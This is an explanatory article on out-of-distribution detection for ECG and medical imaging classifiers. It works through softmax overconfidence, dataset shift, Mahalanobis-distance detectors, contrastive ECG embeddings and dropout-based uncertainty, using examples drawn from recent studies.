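# Out-of-distribution detection in clinical ECG and medical imaging models

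## What it means for patient data to be unfamiliar to a model

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods estimate how much a new input differs from the data used to train a machine-learning model. In medicine, the input may be an electrocardiogram (ECG), a chest X-ray or a photograph of a skin lesion. The usual aim is to send unfamiliar cases to a clinician instead of issuing an automatic diagnosis, because a diagnostic model returns an answer for every input in the right format, even if nothing like it appeared in training.

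An input is in-distribution if it resembles the training data in both its medical content and how it was recorded. Any difference between the training data and the data the model later receives is a dataset shift. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when such a difference may make the model's answer unreliable.

### From a heartbeat to a probability

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each beat produces a P wave when the upper chambers activate, a sharp QRS complex when the lower chambers activate, and a T wave when the lower chambers recover. The signal spans about 2 millivolts and a beat takes about a second, according to *Challenges in the Classification of Cardiac Arrhythmias and Ischemia* (Oporto, Mauricio and colleagues, 2026). A standard hospital ECG has 12 leads, each a view of the heart from a different direction. Handheld recorders,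 smartwatches and adhesive patches usually capture only one or two leads.

A classifier converts this trace into a list of numbers, then uses that list to make a diagnosis. The arrhythmia classifier in *Trustworthy diagnosis of Electrocardiography signals based on out-of-distribution detection* (2025), by Yu, Liu and colleagues, is typical. It has three layers of small filters that slide along the signal and respond to local shapes such as the peaks of a beat. These layers have 16, 32 and 64 filters in turn, and a further layer condenses their output to 64 numbers. A list of numbers that a layer produces to represent the input is called an embedding. The remaining layers convert this embedding into one score for each arrhythmia the model covers. Image classifiers work the same way, except that their filters slide across a picture.

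Recordings with similar features get similar embeddings, so an embedding far from all the training embeddings suggests that the recording is unfamiliar. This sign is not conclusive, because training shapes the embedding around the task, and features irrelevant to the task may barely affect it. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on a classifier of surgical instruments as part of *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of benchmarks for medical images. The detectors often missed moderate smoke in the picture, probably, they suggest, because the classifier barely encoded smoke in the areas without instruments.

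The scores still have to become probabilities. Most classifiers that choose one diagnosis from a list use a function called softmax:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Here z(k) is the score for diagnosis k, and K is the number of diagnoses on the list. If three diagnoses have scores of 4, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. A recording that fits none of the three, with scores of −6, −9 and −10, gets the same probabilities because softmax depends only on the gaps between the scores. Since the probabilities must add up to 100%, a disease that isn't on the list is always assigned to a diagnosis that is. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) makes the general point that softmax confidence measures which known class fits best, not whether any of them fits.

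Some ECG classifiers give each label a separate probability, since one patient can have several conditions. Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026) tested one such classifier in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*. The probabilities need not add up to 100%, so they can all be low at once. But they are not guaranteed to be low for an unfamiliar recording, and the classifier still cannot name a disease that is not among its labels.

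Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of network almost always becomes more confident, rather than less, as inputs move far from the training data. These networks are piecewise linear, made of many flat pieces joined at the edges. Once an input is far enough from the training data, moving it farther keeps it on the same piece, so the gaps between the class scores keep growing and the top probability approaches 100%.

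Medical images are rarely that far from the training data, but a model's confidence can also mislead on images closer to it. The instrument classifier of Gutbrod and colleagues gave an average probability of 79% when it labelled familiar images "Grasper". When it gave the same label to images of robotic instruments from pig kidney operations, which were absent from training, the average was 94%.

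### Ways of being unfamiliar

In a covariate shift, the equipment, the recording conditions or the population changes while the diagnoses stay the same. Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPTOOD*, give the example of an ECG model trained on young adults that then receives recordings of elderly patients from a different device. Recording during exercise or surgery can have a similar effect. In imaging, Gutbrod and colleagues trained a classifier to separate brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of cognitively normal people. They kept every scan from one model of MRI scanner out of the training data and used those scans for testing.

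A semantic shift brings in a disease or a kind of content that was absent from training. Ibrahim and colleagues created one with PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 hospital ECGs in five broad groups: normal, heart attack, conduction disturbance, hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle) and changes in the trace around the T wave. In each of four experiments, they removed one disease group from the training data and left it in the test data. Even if a withheld recording is clean, the classifier has no correct label for it. The brain-scan classifier had the same problem with scans that showed stroke lesions. Its outputs for "cognitively normal" were nearly identical on these scans and on familiar ones, so its confidence did not indicate the stroke.

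Other inputs are corrupted, or should never have reached the model. A loose electrode can obscure the heartbeat with noise, and a nurse can attach the leads in the wrong order. Swapped leads can imitate a heart attack or Brugada syndrome, a dangerous rhythm disorder. Ramadurai, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Frequency of Lead Reversal*, checked 1,000 ECGs at a hospital in Chennai and confirmed misplaced leads in 15 of them by repeating the recording under supervision. The ECG machine's automatic reading detected none of the 15. In imaging, a slice from a chest CT scan can be sent to a model for chest X-rays. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, call this a contextual shift and argue for rejecting such inputs outright, since any prediction on them is meaningless.

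Researchers disagree about which kinds of unfamiliar data a detector should catch. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on general image recognition, follows a common convention in which OOD detection targets only semantic shift. Under this convention, a familiar object in unusual lighting counts as in-distribution because a good classifier should be able to handle it. Gutbrod and colleagues object that medical training data is often too scarce to produce such a robust model, so detecting images from an unfamiliar scanner may be more useful than trying to make the model robust to them. Their view is safer for medicine, at least until someone has tested the model on the new equipment.

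OOD inputs also vary in how much they differ from the training data. Near-OOD inputs differ subtly, and far-OOD inputs differ grossly. For the brain-scan classifier, a scan showing a related disease, such as a stroke lesion, is near-OOD, and an MRI scan of the abdomen is far-OOD. Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect and probably more dangerous, because people have no reason to recheck a plausible image with a plausible label.

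Papers draw the line between near-OOD and far-OOD differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reserves "near" for unseen classes within the same dataset and treats a change of imaging method as far-OOD, whereas Gutbrod and colleagues classify CT scans of their MRI patients as near-OOD. Results with the same label may therefore come from tasks of quite different difficulty.

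### A threshold that failed on a handheld recorder

A covariate shift can make a model fail even when the data contain no new disease. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear recent example. A foundation model is a large network that developers train once on a big dataset and then adapt to many tasks. The team adapted each of seven published ECG foundation models, plus their own model RELAY, to 12-lead hospital recordings from PTB-XL, then tested how well the models detect atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke.

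A recording counts as positive if the model's atrial fibrillation score is above a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of true cases above the threshold, and specificity is the share of other recordings below it. The team set each model's threshold for 90% specificity on 12-lead hospital recordings and applied it unchanged to recordings from a handheld device, whose single lead is roughly equivalent to lead I. Most of the models require 12 channels, so the team filled the other 11 with zeros, while RELAY processes only the available leads. For comparison, the team set a threshold using only lead I of the hospital recordings.

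| Model | Hospital test, 12 leads | Handheld, threshold from 12 leads | Handheld, threshold from lead I |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-JEPA | 98.0 / 90.2 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 78.9 / 81.0 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 96.1 / 89.4 | 3.6 / 95.6 | 5.7 / 93.2 |
| RELAY | 95.4 / 90.9 | 98.7 / 41.4 | 97.6 / 49.8 |

*Sensitivity / specificity for atrial fibrillation, in percent, from Coppola and colleagues.*

The handheld set contains 758 recordings with atrial fibrillation and 5,076 with a normal rhythm. With the hospital threshold, ECG-JEPA labelled nearly all of the normal recordings as atrial fibrillation, while HuBERT-ECG found only about 27 of the 758 true cases. In a clinic, the false alarms would be obvious within a day, but the missed cases would look like healthy patients.

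The last column distinguishes two kinds of damage. ECG-JEPA still separated the rhythms fairly well, but its scores had shifted, and a threshold from lead I recovered much of the loss. HuBERT-ECG could no longer separate the rhythms, which no choice of threshold could fix. The handheld recordings also differ from hospital ones in electrode placement, hardware and noise, so the missing leads may not account for all of the damage.

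An OOD detector could have raised an alarm here, but if it flagged every handheld recording, as it arguably should, there would be none left for the model to analyze. Flagging individual cases is suited to data in which only the occasional input is unfamiliar. Coppola and colleagues conclude that deployment will require recalibration on recordings from the device itself.

### Score, threshold, flag and deferral

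Most OOD detectors share one scheme, which Hong and colleagues write as a rule. The detector computes an OOD score s(x) for the input x and compares it with a threshold τ:

G(x) = 1 if s(x) > τ, and G(x) = 0 otherwise

When G(x) is 1, the detector flags the case as unfamiliar. The next step is deferral, which passes the decision to a clinician. The threshold τ is separate from the one that turns a disease score into a diagnosis. Because nobody has a complete set of unfamiliar cases, it helps that developers can choose τ from familiar data alone, for instance so that 5% of in-distribution recordings score above it.

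The simplest OOD score is low softmax confidence, which has the weakness described earlier. Many alternatives measure distance in the embedding. One is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a recording is from the centre of the training data, scaled by the data's spread in each direction. Developers sometimes prepare the embedding with contrastive learning, which trains the model to place matched recordings close together and unmatched ones far apart. Ibrahim and colleagues place a small, separate network in front of the classifier, so that rejected recordings never reach the classifier.

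A flag marks a recording as unfamiliar but does not diagnose the patient. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that rejecting a recording withholds the prediction and does not establish that the recording lacks clinical relevance. A rare and dangerous disease, for example, should trigger a flag. A flag also does not prove the model wrong, since models misread familiar cases too, and predicting which answers are wrong is a separate task called failure detection.

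Three measures recur in the literature. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With an AUROC of 0.8, the detector ranks four out of five such pairs correctly. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, which makes detectors easy to compare but doesn't show how well one performs at the threshold in use. Researchers also apply AUROC to disease scores. ECG-JEPA's AUROC for atrial fibrillation on the handheld recordings was 0.876, but its specificity at the hospital threshold was zero.

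FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that yields 95% true positives. Papers differ on which class is positive, so FPR95 can measure either of two errors. If in-distribution inputs are positive, the threshold accepts 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. If OOD inputs are positive, the threshold flags 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs it wrongly flags. Lower is better in both cases.

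Coverage is the share of all cases that the model itself answers. A detector that flags every case lets no OOD input through but has a coverage of zero, so a safety figure is of little use without the coverage.

### Why most flags can be false

Of these measures, only coverage depends on how common OOD inputs are, but their frequency matters a great deal in a clinic. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recordings are OOD, and a detector flags half of these and 5% of the rest. It flags 10 OOD recordings and 49 of the 980 familiar ones, so a clinician receives 59 flags, of which about one in six is correct. The model answers the remaining 941 recordings, a coverage of 94.1%, and 10 of these are OOD.

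| | Flagged | Answered by the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| In-distribution | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

With in-distribution inputs as the positive class, this detector has an FPR95 of 50%. Raising the threshold would reduce the 49 false flags but could miss more OOD recordings. Which error is worse depends on the resources each review requires and how well clinicians handle the deferred cases.

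The numbers are invented, but 2% is plausible. Misplaced leads alone affected 1.5% of the ECGs in Chennai, and Ramadurai and colleagues had already excluded recordings too poor to read. The share was much higher in the wearable test set that Ibrahim and colleagues used, where about 16.5% of the ten-second windows contained at least a second of signal unfit for analysis. If the same detector had the same error rates on 1,000 such windows, it would raise about 124 flags, and about two-thirds of them would be correct.

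## Mayo Clinic ECG embeddings tested on Holter recordings

Training shapes an embedding around its task, so a network that learns about more than a single disease might give a distance-based detector more information to use. Lalam, Kunderu and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *ECG Representation Learning with Multi-Modal EHR Data*, using about 9 million ECGs from 2.4 million patients of the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. They trained networks to match ECGs with the patients' health records, then checked whether one of the resulting embeddings could distinguish hospital ECGs from the recordings of a Holter monitor, a portable device that patients wear for a day or more.

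### The contrastive loss, term by term

The model in the Holter test has two encoders, which are networks that produce embeddings. One takes five seconds of a 12-lead ECG. The other takes a list of codes, 121 on average, for the patient's diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions from the year before and the year after the ECG. A small network on top of each encoder converts the two embeddings to the same length so that they can be compared.

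Training proceeds in batches of 256 ECGs and their 256 records. Each ECG has one matched record, its own, and 255 unmatched ones. For the ECG and record of pair i, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is:

loss(i) = −½ log [ exp(sim(e(i), r(i))/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(e(i), r(k))/τ) ] − ½ log [ exp(sim(r(i), e(i))/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(r(i), e(k))/τ) ]

Here e(i) is the converted ECG embedding, r(i) is the converted record embedding, and sim is cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for embeddings that point in opposite directions to 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. The sum in each denominator runs over the whole batch, including the correct match, so each fraction is a softmax over the patients in the batch instead of over diagnoses. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right record for an ECG, and the second is the probability of picking the right ECG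 for a record. The negative logarithm is zero when the probability is 100% and grows as the probability falls. The two halves are weighted equally.

The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar candidates. Suppose a batch has three records, and an ECG has a similarity of 0.8 to its own record and of 0.3 and 0.1 to the others. With τ = 1, the probability of the right match is 48%. Lalam and colleagues set τ to 0.1, which multiplies the gaps between similarities by ten and raises the probability to 99.2%, for a loss of about 0.008 in the ECG-to-record direction. If the 0.8 and 0.3 were swapped, so that the ECG was closest to another patient's record, the loss would be about 5.

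### What counts as a matched pair

Contrastive learning tends to keep features that both members of a pair share and discard those that differ, so the choice of pairs determines much of what the embedding contains. Lalam and colleagues compared their models with three earlier methods that use only ECGs.

In *CLOCS*, Kiyasseh, Zhu and Clifton (2020) pair neighbouring stretches of the same recording, different leads over the same stretch, or both. They reason that the heart's condition rarely changes within seconds and that all leads show the same heart. They acknowledge an exception for conditions that affect only part of the heart and appear in only a few leads. Lalam and colleagues used the version that pairs neighbouring stretches.

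*Patient contrastive learning* (Diamant, Reinertsen and colleagues, 2022) presents PCLR, which pairs two ECGs taken from the same patient at different times, such as 1988 and 2001. It ignores the time between them and any change in the patient's health, so the embedding should retain what is stable about a person. The same idea works outside cardiology, for example in dermatology, where two photographs of one skin condition can form a pair.

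*3KG* (Gopal, Han and colleagues, 2021) creates the pair by altering two copies of one ECG. The method converts the 12 leads into a three-dimensional representation of the heart's electrical activity, rotates and stretches it at random, and converts it back. It then blanks out part of the signal, half of it in the main experiments. The heart's angle in the chest varies slightly between people without medical consequence, so a useful embedding should change little under such rotations.

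Pairing ECGs with health records instead rewards any feature of the trace that helps predict the patient's diagnoses and treatment. This seems to help with diagnosis, including that of pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs), which doctors normally confirm by means other than an ECG. A linear classifier for the condition reached an AUROC of 0.940 on the record-matched embedding and between 0.872 and 0.907 on the ECG-only embeddings, even though all of these encoders had the same design and drew on the same pool of training patients. A network trained from scratch on pulmonary hypertension reached 0.927.

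### Measuring distance in units of spread

The Holter test requires converting each embedding into an OOD score. Euclidean distance from the centre of the training data is a poor choice because embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so a distance that is typical in one direction may be very unusual in another.

In one dimension, the remedy is to divide the distance from the mean by the standard deviation. In two dimensions with independent variances, the same correction gives:

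distance² = (x − mean of x)² / variance of x + (y − mean of y)² / variance of y

For example, suppose the training points are centred at (0, 0), with a variance of 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the centre in ordinary distance. Dividing each squared distance by the variance in that direction gives 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16, so the Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4. The first point is unremarkable because it is only one standard deviation from the centre, while the second is four standard deviations away.

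The numbers in a real embedding are usually correlated, so the cloud is tilted. The solution is to rotate the axes until they line up with the cloud and then apply the same correction. If l(d) is the position of a point along the cloud's own axis d, measured from the centre, and λ(d) is the variance along that axis, the squared distance is the sum of l(d)²/λ(d) over all axes. In matrix form, for an embedding z, a centre m and a covariance matrix S, which records how the numbers vary together, this sum is:

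D(z) = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

If the training embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, their log density at z is a constant minus half of D(z), so training data are rare where D(z) is large.

The training data usually contain several classes, and the embeddings of each class form their own cloud. The standard detector, described in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021), computes a centre m(k) for each class k. It uses one covariance matrix for all classes, based on how far the training embeddings lie from their own class centre. The OOD score is the squared distance D(k) to the nearest class.

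### Subtracting a background cloud

Ren and colleagues found that this score works well on far-OOD inputs but often fails on near-OOD ones. They studied the failure using two collections of small photographs of different kinds of objects. The unfamiliar photographs differed from the familiar ones along the 120 axes with the largest variance. The two collections looked similar along the remaining axes, but those axes still contributed to the sum and obscured the difference.

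Their fix is the relative Mahalanobis distance. It fits one further cloud to all the training data, regardless of class, and subtracts the squared distance D(0) to this background cloud:

R(k) = D(k) − D(0)

The OOD score is the smallest R(k). Apart from a constant and a factor of two, R(k) compares the embedding's probability under the cloud for class k with its probability under the background cloud. The two clouds are nearly identical along any axis on which the classes do not differ, so their contributions cancel there.

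In an invented example of the effect, two classes of equal size are centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each with a variance of 1 in both directions. The background cloud is centred at (0, 0), with a horizontal variance of 10 and a vertical variance of 1.

| Point | D to the nearest class | D to the background cloud | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), in line with a class centre | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
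| (1, 0.5), between the classes | 4.25 | 0.35 | 3.9 |
| (3, 20), far above a class centre | 400 | 400.9 | −0.9 |

The plain distance ranks (3, 3) as less familiar than (1, 0.5). The relative distance reverses this order, which is right if the horizontal axis carries the medical content and the vertical axis carries irrelevant variation. But the point in the last row, (3, 20), is very unlike the training data, and the relative distance gives it the same score as (3, 3) because the vertical axis cancels completely.

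The relative version raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810 on the photographs and from 0.531 to 0.690 on a genomics benchmark. The advantage mostly disappeared when Ren and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained networks on the familiar classes. With one such image network, the plain distance was slightly better, at 0.944 against 0.931. They suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the axes the classes share, which leaves little for the subtraction to correct.

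A later paper, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), also reports poor near-OOD results for the plain Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that Mahalanobis detectors also work much better on some networks than on others. They attribute this to large differences in embedding length, which violate the Gaussian assumption, and show that rescaling the embeddings to a common length helps. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* similarly reports very good results on some image networks and poor results on others that appear similar. For medical images, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, apply the distance to the part of an embedding that a small network fails to reconstruct, and report better results than with earlier distance-based detectors.

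### Hospital ECGs against Holter segments

Lalam and colleagues used the relative version. Their in-distribution data were the hospital ECGs of the pulmonary hypertension cohort, and their OOD data came from INCART, a public database of recordings from St Petersburg. According to PhysioNet, which hosts the database, it contains 75 half-hour, 12-lead recordings taken from the Holter records of 32 patients. Lalam and colleagues cut these recordings into ten-second segments.

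The study compared two embeddings. One came from the ECG encoder trained to match ECGs with health records, and the other from the second-to-last layer of a classifier trained from scratch to recognise pulmonary hypertension. The study set thresholds at significance levels of 1% and 5%, meaning that the detector should wrongly reject that share of in-distribution ECGs.

| | Record-matched embedding | Disease classifier's embedding |
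|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.757 | 0.620 |
| Holter segments rejected at the 1% level | 13.94% | 10.35% |
| Holter segments rejected at the 5% level | 49.67% | 29.87% |

The record-matched embedding was clearly better in this test, but neither detector would reliably protect patients. The better one still accepted half of the Holter segments at the 5% level and 86% at the 1% level. Checking the recording's source would work better, since hospital software generally records whether a file came from a Holter monitor.

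The detector scored about half of the Holter segments as unusual and the rest as ordinary. The AUROC and the two rejection rates imply that a segment not rejected at the 5% threshold outscored roughly 54% of hospital ECGs on average. A recording artefact common to all the segments would more likely have raised all their scores. This is some evidence against the detector responding only to the Holter device, although amplifier settings varied between recordings and could also have split the data.

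### Whether contrastive training explains the gap

Lalam and colleagues conclude that general ECG embeddings detect OOD data better than disease-specific ones. A single OOD dataset is weak evidence for such a general claim. Its recordings yield up to 13,500 ten-second segments, but these come from only 32 people, and segments from the same person resemble each other. An unusual feature shared by a few patients could change the results considerably.

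The two encoders differed in training data and embedding layer as well as training objective. The record-matching encoder learned from about 4.55 million ECGs, and the disease classifier from 200,777, roughly one twenty-third as many. A larger and more varied training set could improve the embedding under any objective, so a fairer comparison would train both encoders on the same ECGs. The classifier's embedding also came from a different layer, just before its final output, and the choice of layer alone can change a detector's performance.

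The team had already trained CLOCS, PCLR and 3KG encoders on Mayo Clinic data for the diagnostic comparisons, but left them out of the Holter test. Including them would have helped explain the record-matched encoder's performance. If all of the contrastive encoders had done well, the reason would be contrastive training or the amount of data. If only the record-matched encoder had done well, the reason would probably be the health records.

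The detector may also have affected the comparison. Mahalanobis detectors suit some embeddings better than others, so a poor result can mean either that the embedding lacks the relevant information or that its shape does not fit the formula. Another problem arises if the team fitted one cloud to patients with pulmonary hypertension and one to patients without it. With only two classes, the background cloud differs from the class clouds only by the extra spread between the two centres. The subtraction then cancels everything except one weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, the one that best separates the two classes in a linear model. Differences between Holter and hospital ECGs that do not change this sum would not affect the score, however large they were, just as the vertical axis had no effect in the example above. Lalam and colleagues report only the relative distance, so the effect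 of the subtraction is unknown, but it may have hidden much of what both embeddings contained.

It is also unclear what the detector responded to. The Holter patients were being tested for coronary artery disease, and PhysioNet notes that the selection favoured people with poor blood supply to the heart, conduction faults and irregular rhythms. Most had extra beats from the heart's lower chambers. The data therefore combine a new device with a different mix of diseases, and an alarm could be a response to either, or to movement and noise during daily life.

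The sampling rate is another candidate. The hospital ECGs contain 500 measurements per second, and the Holter recordings contain 257. Lalam and colleagues resampled the Holter segments to 500, but resampling cannot restore frequencies above about 128 hertz (Hz), which the original recordings could not capture. The hospital signal can extend to 250 Hz. A network could in principle use this missing band to recognise every Holter segment without using any information about the heart.

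Experiments on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity, give some idea of how likely this is. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) altered EEGs from two datasets in controlled ways and measured how well the plain Mahalanobis distance in a classifier's embedding separated the altered recordings from the originals.

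| Alteration | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|
| Removing high frequencies | 0.50–0.54 |
| Using the wrong sampling rate | 0.54–0.65 |
| Changing the reference electrode | 0.79–0.93 |
| Removing low frequencies | 0.15–0.35 |

Removing high frequencies is the closest match to the Holter case, and the detector largely missed it. In the last row, the AUROC is far below 0.5, so the detector scored the altered recordings as more like its training data than the originals. A different method, based on a network that learned the distribution of EEG signals without diagnostic labels, reached an AUROC of at least 0.82 on the removal of high frequencies, which shows that the change was detectable in the signal but that the classifier's embedding had largely lost this information.

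To the extent that EEG results carry over to ECGs, this makes the sampling rate an unlikely explanation for what the disease classifier detected in the Holter test. It could still be the explanation for the record-matching encoder, which had a different objective and might have retained more of the recording's technical properties.

### When an embedding learns the hospital

Three years later, *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* (Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues, 2026) provided direct evidence that contrastive ECG encoders can retain such properties. The team trained encoders on about 5.2 million ECGs from Boston, Nashville, Brazil and Shanghai. Like PCLR, their method pairs two ECGs from the same patient, but it also crops and masks them at random. They trained one encoder on batches that mixed all four cohorts,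 and another on the same data with each batch drawn from a single cohort.

When Khattak and colleagues trained and tested small prediction networks within the same cohort, the mixed encoder's embeddings gave the best average results for predicting age and sex. A problem appeared when they trained the networks on Boston patients and applied them elsewhere.

| Test data | Used to train the encoder | Age error in years, mixed / single-cohort batches | AUROC for sex, mixed / single-cohort batches |
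|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Yes | 7.9 / 7.8 | 0.939 / 0.937 |
| Brazil | Yes | 24.2 / 8.0 | 0.600 / 0.935 |
| Shanghai | Yes | 14.3 / 7.4 | 0.659 / 0.942 |
| UK Biobank | No | 5.8 / 5.9 | 0.974 / 0.977 |
| PTB-XL (Germany) | No | 7.8 / 7.7 | 0.937 / 0.947 |

Clinical predictions were also worse with the mixed encoder. In Shanghai, its AUROC for detecting a weakly pumping heart was 0.581, compared with 0.965 with the single-cohort batches. In Brazil, the AUROCs for predicting death within five years were 0.650 and 0.819, respectively. Training the whole network further on Boston labels did not remove the problem.

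The loss explains how this can happen. In a mixed batch, many of the unmatched ECGs come from other cohorts, so the encoder can rule them out by recognising the equipment. If the batches reflect the number of patients in each cohort, about 65% of the other patients in a Brazilian patient's batch are from outside Brazil. With 1,024 ECGs in a batch, an encoder that gives every candidate equal probability has a loss of about 6.9, and recognising the cohort would reduce it to about 5.9. In a single-cohort batch, recognising the cohort doesn't reduce the loss, so the encoder has to find differences between patients.

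The embeddings are consistent with this explanation. Khattak and colleagues projected them onto a two-dimensional map and measured the separation between groups using maximum mean discrepancy, which is near zero when groups overlap. The separation between cohorts was 0.398 for the mixed encoder and 0.029 for the one trained on single-cohort batches. Within the Brazilian data, the mixed encoder separated recordings from two types of ECG machine even more strongly, at 0.873, while ethnic groups within the Boston data overlapped almost completely, at 0.007. Such maps can exaggerate clusters, so the exact values matter less than the difference between the machine-type and ethnic-group results.

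A further experiment showed that the recordings clustered by machine because of their frequency content, not because of differences between the patients. Traces from the two machines looked alike but had slightly different frequency content, including a small peak near 100 Hz in one of them. When the team adjusted the recordings from one machine to match the frequency content of the other, the two clusters merged. When they adjusted both sets, each to match the other machine, the clusters separated again. All the recordings had already gone through the same filters and resampling, so standard preprocessing had not removed the difference.

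### Could features that hurt diagnosis help detection?

Traces of the recording equipment are unwanted in a diagnostic model but useful for detecting covariate shift. The features that damaged predictions in Brazil and Shanghai might therefore work well for OOD detection. Equipment traces might also explain why the record-matched embedding did better in the Holter test. Neither study tested these inferences. Khattak and colleagues measured predictions, not OOD detection, and Lalam and colleagues did not look for equipment traces.

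The EEG experiments offer some evidence that a detector's sensitivity to technical traces can protect diagnostic accuracy. Bomatter and Gouk mixed correct recordings with an equal number treated as if they had the wrong sampling rate, a purely technical error. The accuracy of a classifier for abnormal EEGs fell from 80.5% to 67.5%. Their label-free detector rejected almost all of the faulty recordings, and accuracy on the remaining 49.5% of recordings returned to 80.7%.

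The mixed encoder of Khattak and colleagues learned to separate cohorts that it had seen together during training, but this doesn't necessarily make it sensitive to equipment it has never seen. On the map of its embeddings, the German recordings from PTB-XL, which were absent from training, overlapped with those from Boston. A detector built on that embedding with Boston as the in-distribution data might flag Brazilian recordings and miss German ones. That would have been useful in this case, since the predictions failed in Brazil and held up in Germany, but there is no guarantee that the recordings a detector flags will always be those on which predictions fail.

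A detector can also be too sensitive to equipment. If a diagnostic model works well on a new machine, flagging every recording from that machine sends patients to clinicians for no benefit. The encoder with single-cohort batches made such flags less necessary because its predictions remained accurate across cohorts, and it is clearly the better choice for diagnosis. A hospital that also wants to detect unfamiliar equipment could use a separate encoder for that, so the diagnostic embedding can remain insensitive to the machine.

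Researchers could easily run the comparison by applying the plain and relative Mahalanobis distances to both of Khattak and colleagues' encoders, with Boston as the in-distribution data, and recording the prediction errors alongside the flags. If the mixed encoder flagged mainly the recordings on which the diagnostic model fails, its equipment traces would be useful for safety. If it flagged new machines whether or not the predictions were wrong, a higher AUROC for OOD detection would mostly mean more unnecessary reviews.

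## An arrhythmia screening system that refuses unfamiliar recordings

Two years before the Mayo Clinic study, Elul, Rosenberg and colleagues had already used traces of a recording's origin as a safety check. Their system, described in *Meeting the unmet needs of clinicians from AI systems showcased for cardiology* (2021), screens ECGs for ten types of heart rhythm and refuses recordings that seem to come from an unfamiliar source. It has separate mechanisms for unknown rhythms, doubtful answers and covariate shift.

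### A yes or no for each rhythm

The system analyses segments of 30, 60 or 90 heartbeats from one or two leads. A shared network computes each segment's features, and ten small classifiers, called heads, each estimate the probability of one rhythm. Each head has its own threshold, so a segment can test positive for several rhythms or none.

One segment in the paper contained both atrial fibrillation and a paced rhythm, in which a pacemaker drives the heart. The system had not learned paced rhythms, but its atrial fibrillation head still returned a positive result. Another segment contained only a paced rhythm, and all ten heads returned negative results. A softmax classifier would have had to label that segment as one of the ten rhythms it had learned.

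Elul and colleagues interpret negative outputs from all ten heads as a sign that the patient is not healthy and has a rhythm the system was not trained to recognize. They infer that the patient is not healthy because two of the heads detect normal rhythm, one in healthy people and the other in patients whose arrhythmia comes and goes. But the heads also miss rhythms they were trained to detect. With thresholds set for at most 1% false positives, the atrial fibrillation head detected 56% of its segments, and the head for healthy people detected 80%. Ten negative outputs can therefore also result from missed atrial fibrillation or a healthy heart. An unfamiliar rhythm could also resemble a familiar one closely enough to produce a positive output, and a few chosen examples do not show how often that happens.

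### Repeated runs with units switched off

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the network several times on the same input. Different units are off in each run, so the probabilities vary. Elul and colleagues compare the average probability with the threshold and report the standard deviation as the uncertainty.

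Another common measure is the entropy of the average probability p̄:

H = −p̄ ln p̄ − (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)

It ranges from 0, when the average is 0% or 100%, to about 0.69, when it is 50%. *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (2026) uses this measure with 50 runs on pulse signals from optical sensors. The two measures can disagree, as an invented example with five runs shows:

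| | Probability in each run | Average | Standard deviation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Segment B | 0.40, 0.50, 0.80, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.61 |

Entropy depends only on the average, so it is the same for both segments. The standard deviation shows that the runs agree on A and disagree on B. Every extra run uses energy, which matters on the battery-powered monitors that Ibrahim and colleagues study.

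High uncertainty can mean that a recording is ambiguous rather than unfamiliar. In *Uncertainty estimation for deep learning-based automated analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2021), a study from Utrecht, cardiologists agreed less on the ECGs with high model uncertainty. Conversely, an unfamiliar recording can have low uncertainty if all the runs make the same mistake, which is quite possible because they share the same weights.

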